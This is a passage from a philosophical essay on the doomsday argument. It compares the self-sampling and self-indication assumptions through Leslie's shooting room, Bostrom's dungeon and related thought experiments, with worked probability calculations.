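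George Sowers made a similar objection in 2002. He wrote that every result in a random sample must be equally probable whenever the sample is taken. But nobody alive today could have turned out to be the trillionth human. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, his 1999 review of Leslie's book, Mark Greenberg also traced the argument to the mistaken idea that we are random samples of our species.

The total number of people could be random even though they arrive in order. Franceschi imagines a machine that picks a numbered ball at random and then ejects every ball up to that number, one at a time and in order, so the number on the last ball is random.

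In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies to Sowers that nobody supposes babies were placed at random points in history. The SSA is a rule about credence, not about anyone's chance of having a particular birth rank. He makes the same distinction against Greenberg in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001).

Bostrom uses a thought experiment about a dungeon of 100 numbered cells to examine whether it matters that people live at different times. A machine tosses a coin, then creates one person in each of the first ten cells if it lands tails, or in all hundred if it lands heads. In one version, the prisoners all live at the same time. In another, the machine fills one cell a day in numerical order, and each prisoner dies before the next appears. A prisoner in this version can be in cell 7 only on the seventh day, but someone who knows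 neither the day nor the cell can't use that fact. Bostrom concludes that the prisoners should reason the same way in both versions.

He seems right about prisoners who don't yet know their cell. People who know their birth rank are in a different position. Another of his examples, from *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), shows how a probability can depend on the way a moment is chosen. A washing machine will stop at some moment in the next hour, with all moments equally likely, and someone looks in after two minutes and finds it running. If they chose the time without regard to the machine, the probability that it stops within the next ten minutes is 10/58, or about 17%. If a computer programmed with the stopping time picked the moment at random from the whole run, the probability is about 53%, because a moment so near the start is more likely to come from a short run.

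The doomsday argument requires people to adjust their credences as if that computer had chosen their place in history, though nothing like it has to exist. Bostrom's reply to Sowers doesn't explain why they should make this adjustment.

### A known risk in a known round

The shooting room is a stricter test than an urn. Suppose a player knows that the dice are fair and which round she is in, so she has all the information that Tracy lacked. She applies the SSA with all the players in the game as her reference class.

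Compare a game that ends in her round with one that lasts a round longer. The longer game is 35/36 as probable. It also has ten times as many players, so on the SSA she is only a tenth as likely to be any particular one of them. If the game that ends now has a weight of 1, the longer game has a weight of 35/360, and each further round multiplies the weight by 35/360 again. Her credence that this roll will be fatal is therefore

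1 / (1 + 35/360 + (35/360)² + …) = 1 − 35/360 = 325/360 ≈ 0.90.

She should be 90% confident of a double six before anyone throws the dice.

The tenfold growth in this calculation depends on people the executioner has not yet called. Her credence would be about 51% if the total number of players only doubled each round, and 99.9% if it grew a thousandfold. So the executioner could change what she should expect from the current roll by changing his plans for later rounds.

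More realistic growth also shrinks the effect. If each new generation made up a tenth of everyone born so far, in line with Leslie's figure for people alive today, and faced a known 1/36 risk of extinction, the SSA credence that the present generation is the last would be 1 − (35/36) × 0.9, or 12.5%. This is far below the game's 90%, but still four and a half times the 1/36 risk.

Because the argument depends on later people in this way, Eckhardt charges that it is retrocausal, meaning that it lets later events influence earlier ones. In a passage that Franceschi quotes, Eckhardt asks how a random selection could "give the appropriate weight to unborn members of the population".

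Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, imagines a world government that expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a probability of 90%. The government resolves that after any burst it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans many times over. On the SSA, it can then be confident that the bursts won't happen. Bostrom argues that the plan would indicate that the bursts weren't coming but wouldn't prevent them, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it.

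That answers the charge of backward causation, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A barometer helps predict rain because falling air pressure affects the barometer and also tends to bring rain. No such common cause connects the dice with the size of the groups waiting outside.

The player's 0.90 also appears to violate the Principal Principle, since she knows that the chance is 1/36. Bostrom discusses this conflict using the example of Joe, who is alone in the universe with a quantum device that outputs a random digit. Unless the digit is zero, another machine will make ten thousand copies of him. Under the SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% confident of a zero, although its chance is 10%. Bostrom answers that the principle makes an exception for the kind of extra evidence Joe has, because Joe knows his own position among observers and objective chances leave out facts about who or where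 one is.

A defender of the 0.90 figure can say the same about the player's knowledge of her round. This reply makes the SSA consistent with the Principal Principle, but it does little to make the figure believable. A glimpse of the dice after they land is evidence because how they fell affects what the person sees. But the player's round number was settled before the throw, and it is evidence for double six only if she already accepts the SSA for players. Bostrom himself calls such results "deeply counterintuitive" and suggests that a modified SSA might avoid them.

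Records of past games would not support 0.90 either, because only one in 36 of the games that reach round two ends there. A defender could reply that the figure is meant for a world with only one game. Bostrom found in 1996 that the doomsday shift depends on how many observers exist whatever the outcome, and with enough other games the SSA answer moves towards 1/36. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, finds this dependence very strange, because it makes our prospects depend on civilisations we could never affect or hear from.

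### The choice of reference class

Eckhardt also objected that the argument has no principled reference class. It is unclear whether the class should include Neanderthals, or descendants who differ greatly from us. Leslie answered that people may choose the class as they like, within reason, and adjust their initial probabilities to match. For example, someone who draws a red ball from an urn can use it to estimate the number of red balls, or the number of balls that are red or green.

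Bostrom agreed in 1996 that there is some freedom in choosing the reference class. But he considered a class of humans and oak trees too wide, since nobody could have turned out to be an oak, and a class of everyone born on or after one's own date of birth too narrow, because it guarantees that one will be among its first members.

In his reply to Sowers, Bostrom applies the SSA to moments in people's lives. A prisoner who has just learned that he is in cell 7 is in a different situation from one who doesn't know his cell, so the two may belong to different reference classes. If the prisoner counts only those who know they are in one of the first ten cells, a tenth of his class are in cell 7 however the coin landed, and his credence in tails stays at 1/2. If all the prisoners' moments form one class, it rises to 10/11. Bostrom thinks reasonable people can choose either class, and concludes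 that the doomsday argument is inconclusive.

Players in the room have the same choice. One who counts only players who know they are in round two will put her risk at 1/36. This lets the SSA avoid the worst result, but it also removes the reason to expect an early end.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) objects to views that leave credences unchanged after someone learns an early rank. A late rank would prove that the population was large. If an early rank never counted against a large population, a person about to learn their rank could expect to become more confident of a large one, whatever the truth. Bostrom's answer is that a prisoner who learns his cell also loses the information that he is ignorant of it, so the usual rule for learning doesn't apply. This won't persuade someone who thinks the lost information is irrelevant to the coin.

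Franceschi seeks a middle position between Leslie and Eckhardt. He compares Leslie's view to an urn filled before the draw with either ten balls or a thousand. On Eckhardt's view, the urn holds ten balls at the time of the draw, and a coin toss determines whether another 990 are added afterwards. Drawing ball 5 raises the probability of the smaller total from 50% to 99% in Leslie's urn but leaves it at 50% in Eckhardt's. Franceschi sees no objective way to choose between the models, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. He then divides each case according to whether a more advanced human subspecies follows ours. Of the four resulting cases, only the one in which Leslie's model applies and no successor appears is frightening, so he gives the frightening outcome a probability of 1/4 and the reassuring ones a combined 3/4.

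This calculation confuses a model with an outcome, because Franceschi counts every case with Eckhardt's urn as one in which our subspecies survives, although a coin toss is supposed to decide whether the extra balls arrive. Someone unsure which urn is right should think the smaller total more likely than not, since its probability is 99% with one urn and 50% with the other.

### People who never exist

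In Leslie's game, people who are never called into the room still exist. If the population is finite and a player applies the SSA to everyone in it, she gets 1/36, because the dice don't affect how many people there are. She gets 0.90 only by leaving out those who never play. But if humanity ends with this generation, the people who would have come later will never exist. This important difference between the game and human history favours Leslie, because a reference class of all humans who ever live already leaves out anyone who is never born.

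Some critics remove the difference by treating possible people as if waiting in a queue. The data analyst Kevin Van Horn does this in *Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders* (2015), a response to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's version of the game, in which a madman kidnaps the players in batches. Each batch represents a generation, kidnapping represents birth, and the madman represents all threats to human survival. Like Bartha and Hitchcock in their first result, Van Horn finds a risk of 1/36 whatever countably additive probabilities a person gives to the batches.

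As a reply to the doomsday argument, this assumes much of what is in dispute. Van Horn's population includes everyone who may ever live, so each person is assigned a place in the order of generations before anything determines whether that generation will exist.

Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, accept part of Leslie's reasoning. They say that, given that we exist, our existing now favours an early end, but our existing at all favours a late one, and in simple cases the two effects cancel. Since nobody discovers that they exist, Bartha and Hitchcock treat our existence hypothetically, as evidence that a person might have lacked. Bostrom, in his annotated list *The Doomsday Argument*, calls this the "disembodied souls approach" and classes it as another version of the SIA.

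Sowers's objection may lead to the same conclusion. In *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments*, Adams (2007) argues that Sowers's thought experiment doesn't show that living people are not random samples, and that its probability model is identical to an earlier one by Dieks, who first suggested the cancellation.

Olum defends the SIA by comparing two ways of choosing people for an experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin and places ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks them at random from a large pool, being picked favours tails by 100 to 1, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. If she had promised to include you, you would learn nothing about the coin from being picked, and being in one of those ten rooms would favour heads by 100 to 1.

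The doomsday argument treats everyone as if they had been promised a place in the game. But if the experimenter might need only ten people, she can't promise places to a thousand. Olum concludes that we should reason like people picked from a pool, since everyone in that experiment can reason the same way. Leslie would answer that there is no pool of possible people to pick from.

### An unknown risk

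Leslie himself accepted that the doomsday shift does not apply to indeterministic dice that a person knows to be fair. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes passages from *The End of the World* in which God throws two dice. You are in a small room containing as many people as will have been born by 2150. Unless the dice show double six, God will also create 90,000 times as many people in a larger room. The SSA would make you more than 99.9% confident of double six. Leslie says that if you know the dice are fair, the probability of double six is exactly 1 in 36.

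He writes that, "unfortunately," this only weakens the doomsday argument. Nobody knows the true chance that humanity will survive for a given time, so our position is more like that of someone who suspects that the dice are loaded. In that case, he thinks, finding yourself in the small room suggests that they landed on double six. Hanson mentioned this reservation in 1996.

Olum suspects that indeterminism mattered to Leslie because an experimenter who must fill the first ten rooms before an indeterministic toss can't give a person an equal chance of being in each room that might be used. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* says that what matters is whether the person knows the chance, not whether the toss is indeterministic.

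The shooting room can easily be changed so that the chance of double six is unknown. Suppose the executioner has either fair dice or a loaded pair that shows double six one time in six, and you think the two are equally likely. You then learn that you are in round two.

If your draft number was fixed in advance, you have learned only that the game survived one roll. The probability of that was 5/6 with the loaded dice and 35/36 with the fair ones, so the odds on the loaded dice are multiplied by

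(5/6) / (35/36) = 6/7.

The SIA gives the same factor, because the average number of people in round two is 7.5 with the loaded dice and 8.75 with the fair ones. Your credence that the dice are loaded falls from 50% to about 46%.

The SSA, by contrast, favors the loaded dice. Under it, a person in round two is most likely in a game that ends there, because round two contains only a small fraction of the players in longer games. The loaded dice end a game in round two about five times as often as the fair dice. Including the longer games, the probability of being in round two is about 0.136 with the loaded dice and 0.027 with the fair ones. This multiplies the odds on the loaded dice by about 5 and raises your credence in them to 84%.

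On either view, each further round survived multiplies the odds on the loaded dice by 6/7, and from round thirteen onwards even the SSA favours the fair dice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued in 2024 that humanity's growth so far is evidence for futures with many more people, but he added that we have a lot of other information and that its combined effect is hard to assess.

*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* works out a more cautious version for human history. Suppose a species like ours has a chance x of ending after 200 billion births, and otherwise ends after 200 trillion. Every such species has 200 billion people with early ranks, so the expected number of early people divided by the expected total is

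1 / (1000 − 999x).

A person with an early rank multiplies their credence in each possible value of x by this factor. If they already know x, their credence in an early end remains x. If they think x is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, their credence in an early end rises from 50% to 82%. It could never go above 90%, because they have ruled out any higher value of x.

The size of the shift depends on how the initial credence is spread across values of x. The paper's four distributions all have an average of 50%, but the final credence in an early end ranges from 66% to 97%. Treating every value of x as equally likely gives 86%. The simple urn argument gives 99.9% because it effectively assumes that x is either 0 or 1.

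The same method works poorly for the endless shooting room, where the expected number of players is infinite. With a cap of 100 rounds, finding yourself in round two would multiply the odds that the dice are loaded by more than three million, because games with fair dice reach the enormous last rounds much more often than games with loaded dice. The plain SSA, which divides by the number of players in each game before averaging, gives a factor of only about 5.

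A supporter of the SIA would say that even the cautious version leaves out a step. Before learning their rank, a person should multiply the probability of each value of x by the number of people it predicts, 1000 − 999x, which cancels the shift exactly.

Bostrom objects to this step with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. On the SIA, a philosopher could tell them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* agrees with Bostrom about rival theories but uses reasoning like the SIA for chance events within a single theory.

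*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* accepts the philosopher's conclusion and argues that the SSA has equally awkward results. If archaeologists found evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, an SSA philosopher could dismiss it because it would make us surprisingly late. The paper also imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, when humanity would otherwise have a long and populous future. Its claim that everyone who rejects the SIA must expect a 47 is too strong, because the cautious version rejects the SIA for comparisons between theories and still puts the probability at 1 in 50.
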